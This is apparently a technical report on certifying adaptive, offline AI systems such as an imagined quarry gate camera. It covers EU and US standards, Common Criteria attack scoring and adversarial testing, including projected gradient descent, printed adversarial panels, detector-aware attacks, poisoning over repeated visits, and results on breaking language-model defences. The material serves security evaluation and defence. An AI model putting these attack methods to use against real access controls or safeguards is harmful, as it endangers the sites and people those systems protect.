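European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by then. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), that standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management and gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. A company can therefore follow the one available standard without showing anything about how its system handles attacks.

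prEN 18282 may be finalised quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote after a positive enquiry and defers comments to the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use this procedure for prEN 18282, any gap in the tests for adaptation that commenters pointed out in summer 2026 would remain in the first edition.

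### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI, a third European standards body, has already published a standard on AI security, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Principle 9 calls for appropriate testing and evaluation, and a companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system meets the standard. The Commission has not cited EN 304 223 as a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

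Two of the principles are hard to apply offline. Principle 11 calls for regular security updates, and Principle 12 calls for monitoring the system's behaviour. The maker of an isolated device can update it only during service visits, and can monitor it only during those visits or by building the monitoring into the device. ETSI also defines data poisoning more narrowly than prEN 18282, as the introduction of malicious data into training datasets. An assessor who read that definition literally might examine how the imagined maker collected its training images but never try to poison the system through the camera at the gate.

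### Aviation

The Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. Article 15(5) therefore influences what those rules will require of an aircraft system, but does not apply to the system directly. The Omnibus extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation, but left aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

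In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed guidance on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning concentrates on models that engineers train and then freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, as a different problem from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The roadmap recommends an incremental approach but does not give applicants a procedure for approving a system that learns in flight.

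Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been developing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for building and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. They planned the first edition for models trained before installation. An applicant who wants to rely on the standard should confirm with EUROCAE that a final edition is available and that its scope has not changed.

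Freezing a model works better in aviation than at a remote quarry. Aircraft return regularly to maintenance bases, where engineers can install a new version of a model after testing it, so an airliner's maker can improve a frozen model every few months. A gate camera that a technician visits once a year would have to run each version for much longer.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

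- a description of each planned modification;
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing the modifications, with the results each one must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several modifications.

Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and keeps the device within its intended use. The changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate, so a general permission to "keep learning" would not qualify.

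The guidance allows local automatic changes. Under it, the manufacturer should state whether software or a person will make each modification, and whether it will be the same on every device or vary between sites or patients. In principle, a monitor could tune itself to the patients of one hospital without anyone at the manufacturer approving each adjustment.

Such a device would have to carry out its own protocol when offline. If the plan requires a modified model to pass a test before use, the device needs to store the test cases, run them, and restore the old model if the new one fails. The gate camera could similarly check each updated reference against 200 stored images of known vehicles. This acceptance test would catch many harmful updates, but an intruder's lorry is unlikely to be among the 200 vehicles, so a reference that had moved towards it could still pass.

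The FDA handles attacks mainly through its guidance on device cybersecurity, which recommends that manufacturers model threats, look for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also lists data poisoning and evasion among the threats to consider. Neither document is binding. The binding cybersecurity duties that Congress added in 2022 apply to devices that can connect to the internet, so a fully isolated device might not be covered.

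### Whether any scheme tests attacks on adaptation

None of the rules in force described above expressly requires testers to attack the way an offline product adapts. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because it combines outside assessment of self-evolving safety components with a duty to withstand malicious attempts. The poisoning tests in prEN 18282 may come closer once the standard is final.

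Other programmes do test products by attacking them. Examples are Common Criteria (the international scheme for evaluating IT security), biometric schemes that present fake faces and fingers, and SABER (a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA). The comparison above covers EU law and standards, civil aviation and US medical devices, but does not include a systematic search of national, military or private schemes. One of these schemes may already test attacks on adaptation, especially in defence, where authorities often keep their test methods secret.

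### Whether to freeze the model

A certification body could avoid much of the difficulty by certifying only frozen models. The model in the field would stay identical to the one the laboratory attacked, and an intruder would gain nothing by trying to retrain the camera over many visits. Inspection would also be easier, because a technician could compute the model's cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any part of the model changes, and compare it with the certified value. On an adapting device, the hash changes during normal use, so a mismatch does not distinguish adaptation from tampering.

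The benefits of adaptation can also be small, as they were in the solar forecasting experiment. A maker may be able to get a similar gain by training on more varied images, storing separate frozen models for day and night, or fitting a wiper to the lens. None of these would give an intruder a way to change the model.

Adaptation is easiest to justify where conditions change in ways the maker cannot foresee and nobody can deliver an update. A frozen gate camera might start refusing the listed white pickup after a dusty month. If drivers had to wait at the barrier every morning, the quarry's staff might prop it open, which would help an intruder more than any poisoned reference. Freezing also preserves flaws, so a panel that fools one frozen camera may work on every camera of that model until technicians have visited them all, although such attacks often carry over between adapting cameras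 too.

Bounded adaptation is a compromise in which the device may change only within a stated set of states $B$. Let $W(f_s)$ be the success rate of the best attack on the device in state $s$. If the device enforces the bound, then an attacker who prepares it over $T$ visits can do no better than the best attack on the weakest permitted state:

$$W_T\le\max_{s\in B}W(f_s)$$

This holds if the conditions on the last visit do not depend on the earlier visits and the attacker has the same actions available then as in a single attack. It lets the laboratory look for weak states within $B$ instead of searching every sequence of visits. Failing to find a weak state does not prove that there are none. The bound can also be pessimistic, because $B$ may contain states that no attacker could bring about.

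The delivered state $s_0$ belongs to $B$, so the right-hand side is at least $W(f_{s_0})$, the value for a frozen camera under the same conditions. Allowing the camera to adapt therefore cannot improve this worst-case guarantee. Adaptation is justified only if it improves performance on ordinary inputs or avoids the workarounds that people adopt when a device keeps failing.

Freezing the model is the safer default for a device that guards something, and the maker should have to justify an exception. The maker can run frozen and adapting copies on the same recordings from realistic sites, as the solar researchers did with their sensor, and measure how many ordinary mistakes adaptation prevents. The laboratory can then measure how much easier an attack becomes when the attacker is allowed to prepare the device first. If adaptation prevents few mistakes, the certification body should require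 the maker to freeze the model. If it prevents many, the body can permit adaptation within limits that the laboratory has tested with attacks.

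## Defining the certified object and the attacker

Before attacking a product, an evaluator has to write down exactly what the certificate will cover and which attacker the product must withstand. The maker has reasons to influence both decisions, because almost any product can pass if the certificate covers little enough or the attacker is weak enough.

Common Criteria, the IT security scheme, has established procedures for defining both the certified object and the attacker. ISO/IEC 15408 contains its requirements, and ISO/IEC 18045 contains the method that laboratories follow. Common Criteria also publishes the two standards itself as CC:2022 and CEM:2022, with the same content, as CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) confirms.

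### What goes inside the boundary

An evaluation starts from the security target, a document in which the maker describes the product, the threats it faces and the security the maker claims for it. The part of the product inside the evaluation boundary is the certified object, which Common Criteria calls the target of evaluation. Everything else belongs to the operational environment, which the laboratory takes as given.

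In *SoK*, a study of failed Common Criteria evaluations, Patel (2026), a former evaluator, stresses that a certificate supports only a narrow claim. A laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target. The certificate does not cover the next version, other configurations or features outside the evaluation boundary, even if customers use those features most.

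The boundary of a certified AI system needs to cover more than a software version. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) include the models, data pipelines, interfaces, operating environment and protective controls, though they have not yet tried their framework on a real system. Berghoff and colleagues note that a network someone else trained may already be compromised when the maker starts work, which is a reason to look at the maker's suppliers too.

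For the invented gate camera, the certified object should contain the network's weights, the normalisation statistics, the stored references, the match threshold and the code that decides when to update. It should also include the procedure quarry staff use to add a lorry to the list. A person makes that change, so it isn't adaptation, but it affects who gets in. The laboratory can't test every list, so it would test the procedure and a few realistic lists.

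### Three ways to scope a product that adapts

The simplest certified object is one frozen state, $s_0$. The maker switches adaptation off, and the laboratory records the state's hash and attacks the camera in that state. The laboratory must also confirm that adaptation is off, for instance by showing the camera several days of traffic and checking that the hash has not changed. The certificate no longer covers the camera after any later change. For a camera that adapts in use, this kind of certificate would stop applying at the first confident match, perhaps minutes after installation.

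A certificate can instead cover the starting state together with the update rule $U$. The maker must document the rule precisely enough for the laboratory to program its own copy, feed the same inputs to that copy and the maker's, and compare the results. The laboratory then attacks the camera with sequences of inputs. An update that follows the rule does not change the certified object, but the laboratory's evidence becomes less relevant as the camera is used. If the laboratory tried sequences of up to 200 vehicles, it learned little about a camera that has processed 20,000. A camera at a quarry with 60 vehicles a day would reach that number in eleven months.

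A technician can verify such a camera with a log, but not with a hash. If the camera describes each vehicle with 512 one-byte numbers, logging them all would take about 11 megabytes a year. The technician could recompute every stored reference from the log and detect whether someone had overwritten the memory. This check would not detect poisoning, because the camera follows the rule correctly when it computes a poisoned reference.

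The widest option covers every state within stated limits, the set $B$. The laboratory needs evidence that the device enforces the limits, including after a power cut, and that it resists attack in the weakest permitted states the laboratory can find. To reach those states quickly, the laboratory needs a test version that lets it load them directly. Patel points out that a test version differs from the product that ships. The laboratory should therefore reproduce its main findings on an ordinary unit and check that the unit lacks the loading function.

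Some limits make the search much easier. Let $z$ be the list of numbers for an approaching vehicle, $r_0$ a reference as first stored, and $r_t$ the same reference after adaptation. The barrier opens if $z$ is within a distance $\tau$ of $r_t$, and the device never lets $r_t$ move more than $\delta$ from $r_0$. Then, by the triangle inequality:

$$\|z-r_t\|\le\tau\ \text{ and }\ \|r_t-r_0\|\le\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad\|z-r_0\|\le\tau+\delta$$

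A frozen camera with the original references and the looser threshold $\tau+\delta$ would admit any vehicle that some permitted reference would admit, so the laboratory can attack that one camera instead of many. This substitution works only while the network stays fixed. The imagined camera also updates its normalisation statistics, which changes $z$, so those updates would need their own limits and tests.

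| Scope | Evidence the laboratory needs | Effect of a change in the field |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen state | The state's hash, attacks on that state, and a check that adaptation is off | Any change takes the device outside the certificate |
| Starting state with its update rule | The exact rule, a check that the device follows it, and attacks that use sequences of inputs | The certificate covers changes that follow the rule, but the tests say less about the device as inputs accumulate |
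| Every state within limits | A check that the device enforces the limits, and attacks on weak permitted states | The certificate covers changes within the limits, and the device must refuse all others |

The certificate for a camera that has to adapt should specify its starting state, its update rule and the limits on its adaptation. The update rule alone may let the camera drift into any state given enough time, and the limits depend on the code that applies them.

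Patel describes the certification of constantly changing products as an open problem and mentions two candidate solutions, neither of which any scheme can yet operate. A scheme could certify the process that produces new versions, or it could certify a small, stable core and accept changes around it. The second approach would leave out the stored references if a camera maker defined the core as the network alone, as it might prefer to do. Those references determine which vehicles get in, so they are what an intruder wants to change.

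### The five levels of vulnerability analysis

Common Criteria describes an attacker by attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. The security target names one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The level determines how hard the laboratory looks for weaknesses and which attacks the product must withstand. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) defines them as follows:

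| Level | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must withstand | Product fails if a successful attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Searches public sources for known weaknesses | Basic | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also considers general types of weakness, without a set plan | Basic | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also follows up suspicious parts of the design documents | Enhanced-Basic | 13 or less |
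| AVA_VAN.4 | Examines all the design evidence by a planned method | Moderate | 19 or less |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Does the same for a stronger attacker | High | 24 or less |

At every level, the evaluator then runs penetration tests, trying the attacks that look possible. The product fails if even one attack within the range succeeds.

Adaptive AI should be evaluated at AVA_VAN.3 or higher. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, Common Criteria does not expect the evaluator to know specific conference papers or university theses. Researchers publish many attacks on machine learning there, so an evaluator could follow the AVA_VAN.2 method correctly and never hear of an attack on test-time adaptation. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the evaluator's search must include these papers and theses.

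Buyers often read too much into a pass. According to FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish scheme, an AVA_VAN.2 assessment does not cover attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator has to report known weaknesses only if an Enhanced-Basic attacker could use them. Certification at a high level does not guarantee security either. Patel cites ROCA, a flaw in how certain chips generated encryption keys, which researchers found in products certified at high assurance levels.

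The 2022 standards recognise both attack-based evaluation, described above, and specification-based evaluation, in which the laboratory checks the product against a detailed specification (ISO/IEC, 2022). The United States mostly uses specification-based evaluation, with the same prescribed tests for every product in a category. This works well when a tester can list what a product should do, such as which encryption methods it accepts. Patel argues that it does not work for a machine-learning component, because nobody can list the component's behaviour and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them. The gate camera therefore needs an attack-based evaluation.

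### How to score an attack

The scoring table in CEM:2022 is the current general one. atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, reports that schemes stopped accepting most new evaluations under the previous edition after 30 June 2024. The evaluator picks one value for each factor and adds them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for a day or less; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; 7 for up to two months; 10 for up to three; 13 for up to four; 15 for up to five; 17 for up to six; 19 for anything longer |
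| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. "Restricted" knowledge is shared by the maker under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. "Easy" opportunity means the attacker needs access for less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product. "Moderate" opportunity means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples.

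Common Criteria acknowledges that nobody has proven these values mathematically and that some technologies may need different ones. A scheme for adaptive AI could therefore publish its own table, as smartcard schemes have.

### Scoring an attack on the gate camera

Suppose the intruder in the invented example has never handled this model of camera. He spends a month reading published papers, training a substitute network on public pictures of lorries, and designing a patterned panel that he hopes will also fool the real camera. He is familiar with image recognition but is not an expert, he uses an ordinary computer and printer, and he needs less than a day at the barrier.

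Now suppose that he buys an identical unit and tests his panels on it at home. The score depends on how much time this saves, which an evaluator would have to estimate. If it halves the work to two weeks, the points change as follows:

| Factor | Without a unit | With an identical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
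| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **8 (Basic)** | **6 (Basic)** |

If either attack works, the camera fails at all five levels. Only the score for elapsed time changes. The score for window of opportunity stays at 1 because the intruder still has to visit the quarry once, though an evaluator who thought the visit carried no risk could enter 0. The score for knowledge is already at its minimum. If the intruder had needed a restricted document to learn the match threshold, owning a unit might have let him measure it instead, lowering the total by another 3 points.

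He could also open the unit and copy the model, a physical attack that may need expert skill and specialised equipment. With the same two weeks, this attack would score 13. The higher score would not help the maker, because one low-scoring attack that works is enough for the camera to fail.

Owning a unit matters much more if the intruder would otherwise have to practise at the gate. Three weeks of practice there would make the window of opportunity "moderate", so the month-long attack would score 11, and a camera that it defeated could still pass AVA_VAN.2. An intruder who could practise on a unit at home would need to visit the gate only once.

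Poisoning is different because the intruder has to change the installed camera and cannot do that from home. If the intruder prepares for a week and then makes twenty short visits over three weeks, the score depends on how the evaluator measures the window of opportunity. An evaluator who counts the full three weeks would rate the window moderate and score the attack at 11 points, so the camera would pass AVA_VAN.2. If the evaluator counts only the time spent in front of the camera, about an hour in total, the window would be rated easy and the score would drop to 8, which means the camera would fail.

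The manual links this factor to the attacker's risk of being detected. At an unattended gate with no remote monitoring, twenty visits may be no riskier than one, so the lower score is the safer choice. The evaluator should decide how to count before testing starts. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has separate factors for access to samples and window of opportunity. The same split would suit an offline camera, since buying a unit and reaching the installed one are different problems.

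Slowing an attacker down can add few points to an attack's score. Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal with 5,026 permitted PINs that allows at most 60 guesses an hour. An attacker would take 42 hours on average to guess correctly, but the attack scores only 1 because nobody controls access to the terminal. A camera that paused after every failed match would gain little for the same reason.

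### What the score leaves out

The general method adds up the effort of finding an attack and of carrying it out, but these can differ greatly for AI. A panel may take weeks to design and seconds to reuse. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which was not yet binding at publication, scores the two phases separately and then adds them. It assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack from a step-by-step script.

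ENISA's points for time show why this matters. Three weeks spent finding an attack score 3, while three weeks spent repeating it score 6. An intruder who needs three weeks to design a panel and under an hour to use it scores 3 + 0 = 3 for time. One who needs three weeks to work out a poisoning plan and another three to carry it out scores 3 + 6 = 9. The smartcard scale would need recalibrating for cameras, but it reflects a real difference between the attacks. One panel may work at many sites, whereas a poisoner has to start again at each new site because every installed camera has its own state.

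Neither total measures how many devices an attack can reach. In a presentation on rating attacks, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, describes the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic". It also notes that smartcards are often hard to update, while connected devices often receive patches. An offline camera is more like a smartcard in this respect, so the evaluator should report beside the score whether the attack also works on other units.

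Published code can quickly lower an attack's score. If someone posted a panel design for this camera, a layman could print and use it within a day. The score would drop from 8 to 1, and the remaining point would be for the visit. Under Common Criteria, freely shared tools can remove the need for expertise, but the evaluator scores the attack as it stands on the day. If a poisoning attack scores 15 because it needs an expert, the camera could pass AVA_VAN.3, and amateurs could defeat it a month later when the expert releases the code. For a product that nobody can patch remotely, the evaluator should also score each attack as if a script already existed, and the certification body should base its decision on that lower score.

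Common Criteria also leaves unlikely events out of its basic model, though an evaluator may use them to justify a different rating. An attack on a camera, for example, may succeed once in fifty tries, depending on the light. One solution is to convert probability into time. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ tries on average. At ten minutes a try, a 2 per cent success rate means about eight hours at the barrier, so the window of opportunity is still rated easy. A rate of 0.1 per cent means about a week, which makes the rating moderate and adds 3 points. If the tries fail for the same reason each time, more tries will not help the attacker and the calculation does not apply.

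A security target for the camera should therefore state a claim that the laboratory can test. For example, it could state that no attack scoring 13 or less gets an unlisted vehicle admitted in more than 1% of tries, in any permitted state, even when the attacker has a script. Patel considers what a classifier's security requirement should specify to be an open question, so evaluators would have to develop such wording as they go.

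### Common scoping errors

Patel identifies three ways to draw the boundary badly: too narrow, too broad, or with important functions handed over to the environment. The study draws on published records and one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, mostly on network and server products, and it does not estimate how common each error is. Applied to the gate camera, its findings suggest these errors to look for:

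- The maker puts the network inside the boundary and leaves the update rule outside. The certificate would be accurate, but the laboratory would never have tried to poison the camera.
- The boundary includes a network bought from a supplier who will not disclose how it was trained. The evaluation stalls while the laboratory waits for evidence that the maker cannot provide.
- The security target assumes that staff check every vehicle the camera admits. Nobody does this at an unattended gate, and the laboratory does not test assumptions.
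- The laboratory tests the camera with adaptation switched off, but the ordinary manual tells the installer to switch it on. Patel found that administrators may never learn that a separate guide to the certified configuration exists.
- A setting that limits adaptation is lost when the power fails. The camera restarts outside its certified configuration and appears to work normally.
- The certificate identifies the camera only by its software version, which stays the same however far the stored references move.
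- The security target names a Basic attacker because that is the easiest to withstand, although the site attracts organised thieves.

These errors take a lot of work to correct late, because the test plan and the documents depend on the boundary. Patel cites two published security targets whose boundaries changed. One boundary grew in response to the certifier's comments, according to the target's revision history. The other lost requirements and gained components during the evaluation.

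An evaluator can catch several of them early by following one image through the camera. The image enters through the lens and is converted into a list of numbers. If the numbers meet the threshold, the barrier opens and the image alters a stored reference used to judge the next vehicle. Every component that handles the image should be inside the boundary, or the security target should explain why an attacker could not use it.

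## Testing attacks on the system as delivered

Testers should first attack an adaptive product with adaptation switched off. This gives the laboratory a baseline, the success rate of the best attack it can find on one fixed state. Testers can then attack the same device while it adapts and compare the two rates to see how much an attacker gains by preparing the device beforehand. Without a baseline, a tester who got an unlisted lorry past the hypothetical gate camera on the twentieth visit would not know whether the first nineteen had helped.

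Evasion attacks are the natural ones to test on the system as delivered, because they leave the model unchanged. The testers state the attacker's goal, choose a varied set of attacks, run them digitally on a copy of the model, and repeat the promising ones in front of the real sensor. People who know the product's defences then redesign the attacks to evade those defences.

### The fixed state and the attacker's goal

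The laboratory can freeze the device as the maker ships it, with a realistic list of vehicles loaded, or after it has adapted to ordinary use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies fingerprint and face readers, takes the second approach in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A product that updates its stored references first practises on its rightful users, and the laboratory then turns the updating off and measures accuracy. Customers will mostly use the product in that practised state. For the gate camera, the laboratory could run the baseline twice, once on the camera as shipped and once after a week of ordinary recorded traffic.

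The goal has to be something the testers can observe, such as the barrier opening for an unlisted lorry. They should count openings instead of high match scores, because other software may sit between the score and the barrier. They may also want to test a second goal, which is to make the camera refuse listed vehicles until the staff prop the barrier open. They would then need a separate success rate for each goal.

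An intruder doesn't care which listed vehicle the camera mistakes the lorry for, so a longer list offers more targets. The FIDO Alliance has a formula for devices that store several fingers. If one reference wrongly accepts a random stranger with probability $q$, then $B$ references together do so with probability

$$1-(1-q)^B$$

If $q$ is 0.01 per cent and the quarry lists 200 vehicles, the result is about 2 per cent. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the strangers aren't trying to get in. An intruder can do better by imitating whichever listed vehicle most resembles the lorry. The laboratory should therefore test the camera with the longest list that the certificate will permit.

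### Choosing attacks and running them digitally

The testers should try different kinds of attack, including some that need no machine learning. For the gate camera, they might rent a pickup that resembles a listed one, print a life-size photograph of a listed vehicle on a banner, and use the model to compute a patterned panel. The attack potential stated in the security target limits how much time, skill and equipment they may use.

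Digital attacks come first because a try takes a fraction of a second. The standard method is projected gradient descent. It starts with a picture of the intruder's lorry and repeatedly makes small changes that bring it closer to a match:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_k-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\|z(x_k)-r\|\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the picture after $k$ steps, $z(x_k)$ is the list of numbers the network computes from it, and $r$ is the stored reference of a listed vehicle. The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would increase the distance between $z(x_k)$ and $r$. The method moves each pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. The projection $\Pi_S$ then moves the picture back into $S$, the set of pictures the attacker could produce. The attack succeeds if the distance falls below the match threshold.

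In most research, $S$ contains the pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. This is appropriate for an attacker who wants to fool a model without a person noticing. At an unattended gate, $S$ should contain every picture that differs from the original only inside the panel, by any amount, as long as a printer can reproduce the colours.

An attack's result depends on settings such as the size and number of its steps, so a badly tuned attack makes a weak model look strong. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) addressed this by fixing the settings in advance. Their suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The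 fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help the attack. Croce and Hein count a model as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. They found models on which some of the attacks failed badly, though at least one always worked well.

AutoAttack has become a common test of robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 defended models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it, on 1,024 images for each model. The leaderboard shows the best known attack result for each model beside the AutoAttack score, because another attack sometimes does more damage.

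The suite would need changes to work for the gate camera. It is designed for models that sort images into fixed categories, whereas the camera compares each image with stored references. The suite also usually allows only slight changes to pixels. The testers can still use varied attacks with fixed settings, but with new objectives written for the camera.

Testers also have to decide how to combine the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) recommends taking the best attack for each image and then averaging. Suppose that one method works on 40 of 100 unlisted lorries and another works on a different 40. Either method alone scores 40 per cent, but taking the best attack for each lorry gives 80 per cent. The higher figure is right for an intruder who owns a copy of the camera and can test beforehand which panel works on each lorry, but it is too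 high for one who has to guess.

A digital attack can also fail because the maker has rounded the network's numbers to eight-bit integers, which may not make the camera any harder to fool. After rounding, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack can't use it to work out how to alter the picture. Testers can get round this by computing gradients on an unrounded copy and checking the finished picture on the rounded model. They can also test their attack code by letting it change every pixel freely. It should then always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture with a photograph of a listed vehicle. If it doesn't, the code is at fault and its other failures are not evidence of security.

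### Repeating the attacks through the real sensor

A picture that fools the model may no longer work once it is printed and put on a lorry. The printer shifts the colours, the lens blurs them, and the lorry may arrive at an angle with the sun behind it. Testers can prepare for this by optimising one panel over many simulated views to reduce the average distance to the reference across different angles, light levels and distances from the camera. They then print the panel, fix it to a lorry and drive up to the barrier.

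Before counting a failed attack in the camera's favour, the testers should check that the panel was printed correctly. The FIDO Alliance requires a similar check of every fake finger or mask. One accepted method is to show that the fake passes on another system without spoof detection. For the panel, the testers could photograph it with an ordinary camera and feed the photograph to the digital copy of the model. If the copy rejects it, the printing has failed and the testers have learned nothing about the gate camera.

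The test plan should spread the tries over the conditions listed in the security target, such as dawn, noon, rain and a dirty lens. An intruder can choose when to come, so the laboratory should report the success rate for each condition as well as the average. A panel that works in 2 per cent of tries overall might work in 40 per cent of those at dawn. The testers should save the camera's image from each try so they can tell whether a failed attack went wrong in the printing, the lens or the network.

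The camera may also fail to respond, for example because it finds no vehicle in the image. The FIDO Alliance counts this as a failed attack attempt, because some products deal with a suspected fake by not responding. The same rule works at the gate if the barrier stays shut when the camera gives no answer. If the maker designed the barrier to open instead, so that a fault would not trap anyone, the testers should count every such opening as a successful attack.

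### Letting testers redesign the attacks

Athalye and colleagues define a defence-aware attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who uses that knowledge and is limited only by the threat model. For the gate camera, suppose that the imagined maker adds a detector $d$ that gives high scores to images with bold repeated patterns, and rejects a vehicle if the score is too high. The testers would change what the attack minimises:

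$$\|z(x)-r\|+\lambda\,d(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the match the attack sacrifices to make the panel look ordinary to the detector. With a suitable weight, the search may find a panel that resembles mud or rust. Testers who never examined the detector would keep printing striped panels and report that the camera stopped them all.

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, each with an evaluation that its designers had found convincing. It concludes from that work that evaluators should design attacks by hand for the particular defence instead of relying on automatic adjustment. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues treat a test against an attacker unaware of the defence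 as only a sanity check. They add that an attack redesigned for the defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it, so if the two score about the same, the redesign was probably poor.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in defences for language models. They tuned general search methods against each of 12 recent defences and ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. Contestants found a successful attack in every scenario in the contest, while a fixed set of older attacks never worked in those scenarios.

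These results don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Nasr and colleagues chose both the defences and the attack that seemed most promising for each. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to test whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A certification body does need to know how hard it was, since an attack that took a rack of processors and a month of expert work might fall outside the range that an AVA_VAN.3 product has to withstand. The study does show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of security. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's language model, likewise accepts fixed attacks for establishing a baseline, then uses redesigned ones to judge its defences.

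Nasr and colleagues also note that simple programs have outperformed people at attacks using altered images, but skilled people still outperform programs at attacking language models. A gate camera probably needs testing by both, because a program will design a better panel than a person could draw but won't produce the idea of following a listed lorry so closely that the barrier stays up.

The testers need the design documents, the source code, the threshold and a budget that the laboratory sets beforehand. If the maker fixes a weakness the testers find, they have to start another round against the fixed version. Athalye and colleagues compare the last round to the final test of a model on data it has never seen. If the maker keeps adjusting the product after that round, nobody has tested the version that ships.

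### How biometric laboratories test spoofing

Biometrics offers the most mature working model for this kind of testing. A face reader has the same parts as the gate camera: a sensor, a network that produces a list of numbers, a stored reference and a threshold. Accredited laboratories routinely attack biometric products with masks, photographs and fake fingers, using agreed definitions of success.

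Biometric tests measure recognition accuracy and resistance to spoofing separately. Testers measure the false accept rate by comparing people's faces with someone else's reference, without any attempt at deception. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate does not show how the product would behave under a dedicated attack. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, Google's guidance for phone makers, therefore adds a spoof acceptance rate, which measures resistance to physical fakes.

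ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the main international standard for testing presentation attacks, in which someone presents a fake or altered biometric characteristic to the sensor. It covers only methods of testing and reporting (ISO/IEC, 2023), so the schemes that use it set the pass marks. Laboratories group fakes into species, which are sets made by the same method, such as gelatin fingers from one recipe, with each fake copying a different person.

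Three error rates are in common use:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that the spoof detector takes for a real person.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that get past the whole system, which means that they pass the detector and also match the stored reference.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector takes for fakes.

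If a laboratory presents 150 masks, and 30 pass the detector and 9 of those also match the reference, the APCER is 20 per cent and the IAPAR is 6 per cent. A buyer who compares two products has to check that their figures use the same measure. The BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that the detector wrongly classifies as attacks.

Laboratories calculate the success rate separately for each species of attack. Suppose they try 14 species 150 times each, and one succeeds 70 per cent of the time while the others always fail. The average over all 2,100 tries is 5 per cent, which looks acceptable, but an attacker would use the species that works.

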